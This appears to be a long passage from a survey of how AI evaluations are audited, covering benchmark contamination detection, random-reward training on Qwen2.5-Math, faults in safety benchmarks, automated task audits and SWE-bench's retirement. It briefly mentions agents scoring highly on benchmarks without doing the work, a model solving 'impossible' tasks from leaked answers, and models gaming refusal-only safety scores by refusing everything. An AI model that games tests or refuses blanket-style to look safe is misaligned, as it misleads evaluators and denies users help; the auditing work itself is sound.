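Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data for test items. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) looked at 30 models and found that developers had released the training data for four and published overlap figures for another five.

Oren and colleagues devised a test that works without the training data. A language model gives a probability to any piece of text. If the questions in a file are in arbitrary order, a model that never saw the file has no reason to find that order more probable than any other. A model trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. The auditor compares the original order with m random shuffles and calculates

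p = (number of shuffles with a higher probability than the original + 1) / (m + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles scores higher than the original order, p = 1/100 = 0.01. If five score higher, p = 6/100 = 0.06. Very small p-values would require a very large number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also developed a faster version. It cuts the file into blocks, compares the score of each block's original order with the average score of its shuffles, and tests whether the average difference is above zero.

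To find out how much the test misses, they deliberately contaminated a small model by training it on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each inserted between one and 100 times. The faster version of the test detected all seven test sets that appeared at least ten times, but none of the three that appeared once. In another experiment, the threshold for detection was about four copies.

False alarms are rare only if the order is arbitrary. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, has a separate file for each subject. The order test flagged 14 of these files in models that could not have been trained on them. Each was flagged in either GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or a model trained only on biomedical papers.

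With the truncation method, the auditor shows a model the first part of a question and checks whether it writes the rest word for word. The result depends on how much the auditor shows. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) with the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025. When they showed 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five exactly and Llama 3.1 8B completed three, but neither completed any when shown 60%. The exact completions must have been guesses, because the problems were written after the models' training data ended. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) studies both kinds of error in this test and cites an argument that short sequences cannot separate memory from predictability.

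The method also misses a lot of contamination. Balloccu and colleagues point out that some commercial models have filters that stop them from reproducing their training text. A model can also benefit from having trained on a question without being able to recite it.

### Audits of many papers and models

Balloccu and colleagues audited researchers instead of models. In 2023, OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on conversations from the ChatGPT website, but not on data sent through its API. Anyone who pasted a test into the website was therefore giving OpenAI a copy it could train on. Of the 212 relevant papers the team found that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, 90 (42%) had used the website. Together, the researchers behind these papers had exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets, including almost all the items in more than half of those datasets.

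These figures measure exposure, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of this material it used for training. The total may be too high, because the team assumed that authors had used a whole dataset unless they mentioned a sample. But it also leaves out unpublished experiments.

The best-known fresh twin is GSM1k. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. A slightly harder twin would make every model look contaminated, so they matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, then checked the match in three ways. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new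 ones. Two language models from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse in almost every size and version, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. For a model that solves about 70% of the problems, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a small drop in one model is weak evidence of contamination, much weaker than a drop throughout a family.

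Even the worst affected models could solve many new problems. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but still solved over half of them.

Contamination was probably only part of the reason scores dropped. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops gave the text a fairly low probability. Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that the reward model used to train it passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. Developers may also have collected training problems that resembled the benchmark, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it.

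The order test had not detected contamination with GSM8K. Oren and colleagues got p = 0.51 for Mistral-7B. A nonsignificant result on one test therefore does not rule out contamination.

More recent audits disagree about how common contamination is. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) compiles earlier checks of ten open models on seven multilingual tests, and marks 53 of the 64 model-test pairs checked as contaminated. Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, flagged 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions in an audit of six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The figure for philosophy was 66.7%, but that is probably only six questions out of nine, since 513 questions over 57 subjects average nine per subject. Reddy worked without the models' training data, so a match in wording could show that a question was available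 to developers, but not that they trained on it.

Contamination detectors have done poorly when auditors checked them. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) covers 25 models, and only 201 of its 335 audit outcomes (60%) were correct, according to *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026). Many detectors compare a model's behaviour on the test with its behaviour on text it has not seen. If the unseen text differs in style or subject, that difference may cause a false alarm. Other audits used too few items to detect contamination, and the auditors could easily have taken the result as a sign that the model was clean.

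Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured their detector's errors before using it. They compared each model's score on the original questions with its score on paraphrases. Since a paraphrase can be harder than the original, they then subtracted the gap that a clean model showed. This correction mattered a great deal on HellaSwag, where even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases.

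Xiao and Cheng then tried the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. It caught six of eight models trained on the original test under standard settings, and five of eight trained on it only once. It caught none of the eight trained on the paraphrased test. Those models had memorised the paraphrases, but this showed up only when Xiao and Cheng compared the paraphrases with newly written questions. The method raised no false alarms, but they tried it on only two clean models.

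47 public models ranked almost the same on the original questions as on paraphrases, with a correlation of 0.997 and no model moving more than three places. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination raises most models' scores by similar amounts. In that case, contamination acts like the shared bias b in a set of studies, and comparing models will not reveal it.

This is reassuring for people who only want to know which model is better, but less so for those who want to know whether a model is good enough for a job. The ranking result is also weaker than it looks, because the models ranged from small to very large and most were unlikely to change places. Near the top, a shift of three places can matter a lot. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

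### Random rewards on Qwen2.5

In 2025, several groups reported that language models could be trained to do better at mathematics with little or no information about the right answers. In this kind of training, a program usually gives each of the model's answers a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The groups replaced the correct answers with something easier to obtain, such as the model's own most common answer, and still reported large gains.

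In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with different kinds of rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and assigning each reward by coin toss raised it by 21.4.

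The coin toss plays the same role as the resting brain scans in the fMRI case. It carries no information about mathematics, so the gain had to come from something else. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, gained little from random rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues also retested two of the published methods, which also worked on Qwen models but often failed on others. They list ten recent papers on this kind of training that relied mainly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

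They argue that random rewards strengthen habits the model already has. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It was right in 61% of the answers with code and 28% of those without. Random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points without any training.

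Random rewards can have this effect because of clipping, a safety limit in the training algorithm. Random rewards push each word's probability up as often as down, so without clipping the pushes should cancel out. With clipping, once a word's probability has moved more than, say, 20% from its starting value, the algorithm discards any push that would take it further away. A word that starts at 50% can reach both of its limits, 40% and 60%. For a word that starts at 85%, the limits are 68% and 102%, and no probability can go above 100%. Clipping therefore only blocks downward pushes on that word, and words that were already likely tend to become more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains.

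Wu and colleagues accept that clipping strengthens outputs that are already likely, but think that in this case those outputs were mostly memorized answers. They gave each model only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and correctly answered 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test published in May 2025, after both models' release, neither model completed any problems.

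They then wrote a program that generates random arithmetic problems, such as long sums of fractions and squares, which no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with five or ten steps. Accurate rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance.

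Wu and colleagues also traced part of the gains to the chat template, the standard text that developers put around a prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much better before training when they left the template out. Much of the apparent learning on MATH-500 was therefore recovery from a low starting score caused by an unsuitable default template.

The evidence that the model had seen MATH-500 is very strong, but the evidence that this explains the gains is weaker, because the new arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in ways besides being new. They are a different kind of problem, and Wu and colleagues gave partial rewards for close answers because the correct answers often have many decimals. Writing code that cannot run may also help less with long calculations. Shao and colleagues had found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not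 do by reciting stored answers. It could have learned the templates, though, and it stopped using code when they told the same problem as a different story.

AIME 2025 is a useful check because its problems are closer to those in MATH-500 and the models could not have seen them. Shao and colleagues' own results on it favour Wu's side. Rewards computed without correct answers changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. One problem out of 30 is worth 3.3 points, so these results are hardly distinguishable from no change.

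In the revised abstract of their paper (February 2026), Shao and colleagues still attribute the gains to clipping and the coding habit, and do not mention contamination. But they now say that gains from random rewards can occur without "genuine capability improvements", which is closer to Wu's position than their first version was. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorisation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026), Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards can help even without contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

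Whichever of these explanations is right, the original papers shared the specification mistake of treating a higher MATH-500 score as evidence that a training method taught mathematics. On this model, random rewards could produce much of the same gain. If the correlation between the papers' errors was 0.8, ten papers that agreed provided about as much evidence as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent papers. Anyone could have exposed the problem by adding a random-reward run or a second family of models, and an auditor could easily check papers for both.

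### Where contamination audits work and where they fail

Contamination is easier to audit than most shared mistakes. Once auditors have decided what counts as a copy, a program can search for copies, so the result does not depend on human coders who share the field's habits. Newly written questions also give auditors a standard outside the contaminated data. And auditors can measure sensitivity by deliberately contaminating a model and counting how often they detect the contamination, as Oren's team did. They have no equally simple way to measure sensitivity when reading papers for bad definitions.

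However, planted faults only show how well a method finds faults of the same kind. Xiao and Cheng's main test completely missed paraphrased leaks, and translation can also hide leaks. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), four models trained on Arabic versions of English tests all scored higher on the English originals, although a search for shared English wording would have found nothing.

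When training data is secret, outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour, which later training can change. *How Much Is Left Matters* cites a finding that a brief round of reinforcement learning can hide contamination from an earlier stage. Models that can browse may also find the questions and answers online during the test, as *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) notes. An auditor would not discover this by searching the training data, but might by checking a log of the pages the model visited.

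Very old tests are hard to audit because auditors run out of clean models to compare with. Xiao and Cheng first tried sorting 12 models by whether their training data ended before a benchmark's release. For nine of the 11 benchmarks, every model could have seen the test. With 69 models, the few clean ones were so old and weak that the comparison was useless. This is a case where everyone makes the same mistake, and the remedy is to write new questions.

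*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that when developers keep refreshing a test, the new questions do not fix a bad definition. GSM1k was free of contamination when Zhang, Da and colleagues used it, but it still tests only school arithmetic.

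## Auditing alignment benchmarks

An alignment benchmark is a standard test of whether a model behaves as intended, for example by being safe, honest or harmless. People disagree about what counts as harmless more than they do about the answer to an arithmetic problem, so the builders of these tests have more choices to make and more chances to make the same mistake. Auditors have read the papers that introduce the benchmarks, compared models' scores across benchmarks, and inspected the tasks and scoring code.

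### Reading the papers

Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks of all kinds, including alignment benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 by hand and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

This process probably missed some benchmarks. In a trial on 50 articles, GPT-4o mini's choices scored 84% on F1, a kind of average of precision and sensitivity. If its sensitivity was also about 84%, it rejected roughly one in six eligible benchmarks. The review also leaves out tests that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

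Two of the experts coded each of 46 papers, and they often disagreed. The average kappa over 30 questions was 0.524. For a yes/no question, this version of kappa assumes that coders would agree half the time by chance, so 0.524 would mean the same answer for about 76% of papers. Coders probably find it easier to agree on whether a paper has error bars than on whether a definition is contested, but the average doesn't show how agreement varied between questions.

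Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests and another refuses 90. If the requests are a random sample from a larger set, the 5-point gap has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. A test of this size can also miss rare failures. A model that fails to refuse 3% of such requests has about a 5% chance of refusing all 100.

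Leaving out an uncertainty estimate is hard to defend, since the basic calculation needs only the score and the number of questions. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, and the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. So about 37% of all the benchmarks had a contested definition, and another 22% had none. Alignment benchmarks made up 8.1% of the sample, or about 36. Bean and colleagues say these often have contested definitions, and give "harmlessness" as the example.

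No definition of harmlessness will satisfy everyone, so a contested definition is not necessarily a mistake. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders still state a definition and say what it leaves out. Omitting the definition is harder to excuse, because nobody can then tell whether the tasks fit what the benchmark is meant to measure.

### What safety benchmarks leave out

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks that deal only with safety. They describe their counts as indicative trends, not precise measurements.

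The audit found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks (81%) test only known risks with triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Another 33 search for new ways to trigger known kinds of failure. Five cover problems that researchers have documented elsewhere but rarely treat as safety issues, such as a model's poor performance on unfamiliar data. Only two look for behaviour that nobody had anticipated.

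Builders have good reasons to test for a fixed list of known failures. Nobody can write a question about a failure they haven't thought of, and a fixed list lets people compare this year's models with last year's. But builders can still search for unexpected failures. One of the two exceptions did this by using a language model to write large numbers of test questions, which exposed new kinds of failure. Using a fixed list becomes a mistake when builders present the score as a measure of safety in general, and only 72 of the 210 stated explicitly what their tests miss.

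Yu and colleagues also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-fail rates. Suppose model A fails on four of 100 requests by making a rude joke, and model B fails on two by giving usable instructions for a weapon. B gets the better score, although most people would consider it more dangerous.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels, for instance with earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on the authors' own judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason. A benchmark builder could reasonably prefer pass-fail scoring to an arbitrary scale from 1 to 5, because people can agree more easily on whether an answer is harmful than on how harmful it is. The builder could still report results separately for jokes and weapons, which doesn't require a scale.

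Another 143 benchmarks (68%) use isolated exchanges with a single prompt and a single answer. Yu and colleagues give an example from a bias test, in which a doctor mentions two patients, one slim and one obese, and the question is which of them has had healthy habits. They object that real medical questions involve much more context. The test's builders could reply that they left out the context deliberately, so that a model could only pick the slim patient by relying on a stereotype. The question is a fair test of whether a model will use the stereotype when it has no other information, but weak evidence about how it would treat an actual patient.

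Nearly all the benchmarks (94%) acknowledged uncertainty, though typically in a disclaimer. Bean and colleagues' figure was 16.0%, partly because the samples differed, but also because they counted benchmarks that calculated uncertainty, not just those that mentioned it. Mentioning uncertainty is much easier than calculating it, so an audit that checks only for mentions will find few problems.

### An arithmetic check on the safety audit

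Yu and colleagues propose a way to relate benchmark scores to real use. A refusal rate treats all kinds of harmful request as equally common, so they multiply the failure rate by how often people actually make such requests:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They illustrate this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, and request frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Two of the four results in their main table do not follow from the numbers beside them.

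| Category | Refusal rate in main table | Share of real requests | Result in main table | Result recalculated from main table | Result in appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 (recalculated) |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 | 0.0115 |

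The discrepancy arises because the main table swaps the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content, but not their request frequencies. In the appendix, the refusal rate is 0.848 for violence and 0.806 for sexual content, and both products are correct.

The general point still holds, since similar refusal rates can go with very different exposure. But the main text identifies violence as the high-frequency category when it should be sexual content, which is about ten times as frequent. A developer who used the main table to set priorities would start with the wrong category. Statcheck catches this kind of error in psychology papers, and a program that multiplied the columns would have caught it here.

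The proposal has a drawback for benchmark builders, because exposure depends on who uses a model as well as how it behaves. Yu and colleagues demonstrated the proposal by testing how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, they estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has about 14 times the potential-harm burden of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, although both models gave below-standard responses 12.5% of the time. The gap comes from the assumption that ChatGPT has a 59% share of use and Claude 3%. The estimate is useful to a public-health official deciding where to intervene, but it doesn't show which model gives better advice.

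### Comparing safety with capability

An auditor can learn some things from models' scores that no paper would reveal. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues gave each model a general capability score, based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked how closely safety scores correlated with it across models. The correlation was high on many safety benchmarks, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to. Yu and colleagues repeat the warning that safety scores may mostly reflect capability.

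A high correlation between capability and benchmark scores does not prove that the benchmark is bad. Suppose a truthfulness test asks hard medical questions. A model that knows more medicine will give fewer false answers, which benefits patients, but the score would not measure whether the model says what it believes. If the correlation is 0.9, capability accounts for about 81% of the variation in scores (0.9²), and any effect of a new honesty method would have to appear in the remaining 19%. The builder would be wrong to call the test a measure of honesty, or to credit the new method with a gain that came from a larger model.

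The choice of models also affects how strongly tests correlate. If some models are tiny and others very large, almost any two tests will correlate, because the tiny models do badly on both. The same problem affected the evidence that contamination leaves rankings unchanged.

Some safety scores do not rise with capability. Yu and colleagues' appendix lists the refusal rates of 20 models on the AIR 2024 benchmark. The larger version of Llama 3 refused 65% of requests and the smaller version 71%. GPT-4o refused 53%, while an early version of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 64%. These scores can't be measuring only capability, but because they count only refusals, a model could score well by refusing everything.

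### Inspecting tasks and scoring code

A paper can describe a sensible test even when the benchmark's files contain a wrong answer or a scoring script that checks for something else. Until recently, finding such faults took large teams of experts. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for an average of about $0.60 per task.

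The Auto Benchmark Audit tool works in two steps. One agent downloads a benchmark's files and locates the instructions, reference answer and scoring code for each task. A second agent, based on Claude Opus 4.7, reads these and looks for faults in the instructions, the scoring, or the software and files the task depends on. It must cite the files that support each finding.

The agent judges severity by imagining that five experienced developers are given only the instructions. There is no fault if most of them could reliably produce something the scoring accepts. A fault is minor if an expert could work out what to do with some effort, and major if the task is almost impossible to understand without more information or if the scoring tests for something different from what the instructions describe.

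The agent found major faults in 25.7% of all tasks. Safety and alignment had the highest rate of the nine domains, at 42.2%, and mathematics the lowest, at 13.2%. About half the faults in safety tasks were in the scoring. Wang and colleagues blame complicated grading, which often relies on a language model as the judge.

The 42.2% needs some unpacking. Three of the 22 safety benchmarks are not ordinary tests of a model. BenchmarkCards is a collection of structured descriptions of benchmarks, BenchRisk rates the ways benchmarks can fail, and PrefCleanBench compares methods of cleaning preference data. The agent flagged between 96% and 99% of their tasks, perhaps because there was no ordinary question with an answer to check. Without these three, the rate is about 36%. (The separate counts for the 22 benchmarks also add up to 1,621 flagged tasks, while the summary table has 1,646, but this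 makes little difference.)

Fault rates also vary enormously between safety benchmarks, so the average for the whole domain is a poor guide to whether a particular one can be trusted. The agent found major faults in 3% of the tasks it checked from SAGE-Eval and 88% of those from SeCodePLT. The median rate for a safety benchmark was about 27%.

Some of the flags may be false alarms, because the agent counts it as a fault if the instructions, the files provided and ordinary expertise are not enough to work out what the scoring requires. That rule suits programming tasks, but the builder of an honesty test may hide the scoring criteria on purpose, since a model could lie less than usual if the instructions revealed that the test was about lying. Wang and colleagues did tell their first agent to describe both a successful attack and a safe response when it prepared security tasks, which should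 help with some of these cases.

The researchers validated the tool in several ways. In the table, a finding counts as correct only if it identifies the same underlying fault that the human reviewers found.

| Check | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that maintainers fixed in Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work | 67% | 58% |
| Faults that experts found in 50 bioinformatics tasks from BixBench | 63% | 50% |
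| Confirmed faults in ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis | 83% | 41% |
| Human review of 56 major findings from 12 leading benchmarks | Not measured | 73% |
| Human review of 25 major findings from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | Not measured | 92% |

The precision figures in the first three rows are probably too low, because a finding counts as wrong if it is missing from the human list, even when the fault is real. The last two rows are better evidence, since people judged the findings directly.

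None of these checks involved a safety benchmark. The 12 benchmarks in the human review cover coding, web browsing, finance, mathematics and other work. If the 73% precision also applied to safety tasks, roughly 31% of them would have a real major fault, but precision could easily be lower for tests that deliberately hide their scoring. The 42.2% justifies a closer look at safety benchmarks but does not establish how many of their tasks are faulty.

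The audit also misses faults. Both headline rates come from reading only the task files. For eight benchmarks, Wang and colleagues also gave the agent records of models attempting the tasks, and it flagged more major faults. On average, the audit of files alone had caught only 53% of the major faults the agent found with these records.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The history of SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, provides an outside check on how much an automated audit misses. Each problem comes from a real issue reported in an open-source project. A model reads the issue and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. OpenAI created this version in 2024 because the original SWE-bench had many unfair problems. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

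OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

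The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required details missing from the issue. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a model could fix the issue correctly and still fail because it chose another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the issue. One of these problems came from a code change that fixed three issues. The tests covered all three, but the model saw only one.

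These 82 problems mean that at least 16% of the benchmark is faulty, since OpenAI did not audit every problem. Wang and colleagues' audit of the files found major faults in only 21 of the 500 problems, so their agent caught at most about a quarter of OpenAI's 82. Wang and colleagues correctly point out that it flagged both of the problems OpenAI described as examples, but those two examples make the agreement look much better than the totals do.

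Part of the gap may come from the teams using different thresholds for what counts as a problem. The agent flagged 57 problems when minor faults are included, still fewer than 82. It did better when it had records of models' attempts, and human reviewers confirmed 92% of the 25 findings they checked from that version.

OpenAI audited problems that its model often failed, an approach that helps find tests that reject good answers but can miss tests that accept bad ones. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes an experiment that looked for bad answers that tests had accepted. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid maintainers of three of the 12 projects to review proposed code changes, including the original human fixes for comparison. The maintainers would have turned down many changes that had passed the tests.

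Some evidence came from test runs in which GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning drew on knowledge of the project's later release notes. Impossible problems are therefore useful for detecting whether a model has seen the answers, since a model that solves one probably has.

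OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed 200 of them as broken, and a separate review by engineers confirmed 249. The true number could be higher because the reviews covered only the flagged tasks.

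Other estimates for SWE-bench Pro vary. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. Wang and colleagues' agent found major faults in 12% of the tasks and faults of any kind in 31%. Counting minor faults can more than double the estimate, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which faults it includes.

The builders deserve some sympathy, because a good test must accept every correct solution, however unusual, and reject every shortcut. OpenAI explains that programmers wrote these issues and tests to work with one another, often over long discussions, not as exam questions. Some users still consider a flawed benchmark worth running. Epoch AI labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but evaluates models on 484 of its problems.

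### Using several AI auditors

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* that repeated expert review can miss obvious faults because people who have written a solution tend to assume its choices are self-evident and forget to put them in the instructions. Their tool, BenchGuard, uses a language model to compare a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software environment, and to report any mismatches.

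An audit of ScienceAgentBench found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors confirmed, although nine subject experts had helped review the tasks before release. In one task, the instructions name a data file recorded at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution reads a file recorded at 100 hertz. In another, the model must list drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the scoring script looks for the drugs' ordinary names. A model that follows the instructions will fail these tasks. These are mistakes regardless of what one thinks the benchmark should measure.

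The 12 faults are a poor basis for measuring sensitivity because they came from the audit itself. Wang and colleagues used the same 12 for one row of their validation. BixBench is a fairer test, since experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks, correcting 24 faults. The best single model found 13 of these, and five models together found 20, for less than $15.

If the five models had missed faults independently, at their individual rates, all five would have missed about one of the 24 faults (5%). Instead, all five missed the same four. The numbers are small, but the result is consistent with Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which programs written by different people failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some faults are probably hard for all current models, so adding a sixth might not help much.

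People and models missed different things. All five models flagged that one reference solution silently dropped two samples, which the expert review had not marked as a fault. The models also produced 383 findings for the 50 tasks, and someone has to sort through them because many are duplicates or disputable. Tu and colleagues spent less than an hour on the findings that did not match the experts' list, which is much less work than recruiting six engineers for every problem.

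Other auditors focus on whether a model could get a high score without doing the work. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten popular benchmarks for AI agents this way and found 219 flaws.

So far, task audits mostly cover the kinds of test that are easiest to check. BenchGuard excludes open-ended conversation, and Auto Benchmark Audit excludes benchmarks with inherently subjective scoring. Neither audit therefore covers alignment benchmarks that ask human judges whether an answer is kind, manipulative or fair.

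### Sorting faults by the evidence that reveals them

| Evidence | Fault | Mistake or defensible choice? |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | No definition of what the test measures | Mistake |
| The paper | A contested definition | Defensible if the authors state it and its limits |
| The paper | No estimate of uncertainty | Mistake when the authors compare models |
| The paper | Only known risks | Defensible unless the authors claim to measure safety in general |
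| The paper | Pass-fail scoring | Defensible for similar harms, misleading when they differ greatly |
| The task files | A wrong reference answer, or scoring that contradicts the instructions | Mistake |
| The task files | A requirement missing from the instructions | Usually a mistake, but sometimes necessary in a test of honesty |
| Model behaviour | Safety scores that closely follow capability | Depends on what the authors say the score means |
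| Model behaviour | Success on impossible tasks | A sign that the model has seen the answers |
| Model behaviour | Passing answers that experts reject | Mistake if the authors claim to measure acceptable work |

Faults in the paper describing a benchmark are the easiest to count, and alignment researchers have counted them most thoroughly. They are also the faults that benchmark builders can most often dispute, because whether something counts as a fault depends heavily on the paper's claims. Faults in the task files are more clear-cut, but automated audits for them have not yet been shown to work on safety tests.

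Auditing the benchmark that counts only refusals requires more than one kind of evidence. The paper contains the claim that a high score means a safe model, and the files contain the scoring rule, but neither shows how much the mismatch between them matters in practice. To find out, an auditor could write a program that refuses every request, run it on all 210 safety benchmarks, and count how many rank it above a careful, helpful model.

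## Auditing reward models

Developers usually start a reward model from a published language model, train it on preference data that someone else collected or generated, and compare the result with competing models on a public benchmark. Reward models from different companies can therefore share a base model, preference data and a benchmark, and a fault in any of these can affect every reward model that uses it.

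### Test prompts in the training data

RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues released in 2024, was one of the first benchmarks for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the reward model gets a point if it scores the better answer higher.

In September 2024, the AI developer Skywork released a set of about 80,000 preference pairs, and some of the top models on the RewardBench leaderboard trained on it. Nathan Lambert, the benchmark's lead author, then discovered that the set contained some of the benchmark's prompts. Writing as natolambert, he described the overlap in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. The search for overlap counted two prompts as a match if they shared at least seven consecutive words.

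| Part of RewardBench | Matches |
|---|---|
| Coding | 297 (Rust 53; Python, Java, JavaScript and Go 50 each; C++ 44) |
| Mathematics | 233 |
| Requests a model should refuse | 65 (dangerous 32, offensive 31, other 2) |
| LLMBar, a test of instruction following | 36 |
| AlpacaEval, general requests | 32 |
| MT-Bench, general conversation | 10 |

That makes 673 matches in a benchmark of about 3,000 prompts, but the true overlap is probably smaller. Lambert's script searched the six sources of the Skywork data one at a time, so it could count the same prompt more than once. RewardBench also repeats its coding problems in six programming languages, and about 50 problems may account for nearly all the coding matches. The script compared only prompts, and the Skywork data may have paired them with different answers. A reward model trained on that data could still benefit, for example by learning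 which solution to a maths problem is right.

The test prompts probably entered the Skywork data through the part generated with Magpie, a method in which developers give a chat model an empty template and the model fills in a user's request. The contaminated source used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Lambert would never have expected such data to contain test prompts, and thinks Meta had probably trained on some of them, so that its model reproduced them. Nobody has traced each prompt, so this remains a guess. Some prompts in LLMBar also came from popular training sets, so in those cases the training data may have leaked into the test.

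If the guess is right, Skywork could have contaminated its data without copying from RewardBench, and so could other developers who generated prompts with the same Llama model.

Lambert published a cleaned version of the dataset without the matching prompts, and the RewardBench leaderboard now flags models known to have been trained on the original. Skywork also released a second version with the overlap removed. The flag depends on developers disclosing their training data, so they can avoid it by keeping the data secret.

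### A test for one suspicious score

Skywork did not release the data for its next series of reward models, which appeared in July 2025. It reported large gains on seven benchmarks for its best model, although the model had only 8 billion parameters and scored each answer in a single step. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) thought the results sounded too good to be true and looked for an indirect way to check them.

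The check used JudgeBench, where a reward model has to score a correct answer above an incorrect one. Its 154 knowledge questions end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times, as in "KKKKK". The instruction makes answers easier for a program to read but has nothing to do with whether they are right. Wang deleted the instruction from the questions and the repeated letters from the answers, leaving each answer's chosen letter stated once, and then scored five Skywork models again.

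| Skywork model | Drop in points | Accuracy before the deletion | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B v2-40M (the best model) | 13.6 | 80.5% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3 8B v2 | 5.9 | 69.5% | 63.6% |
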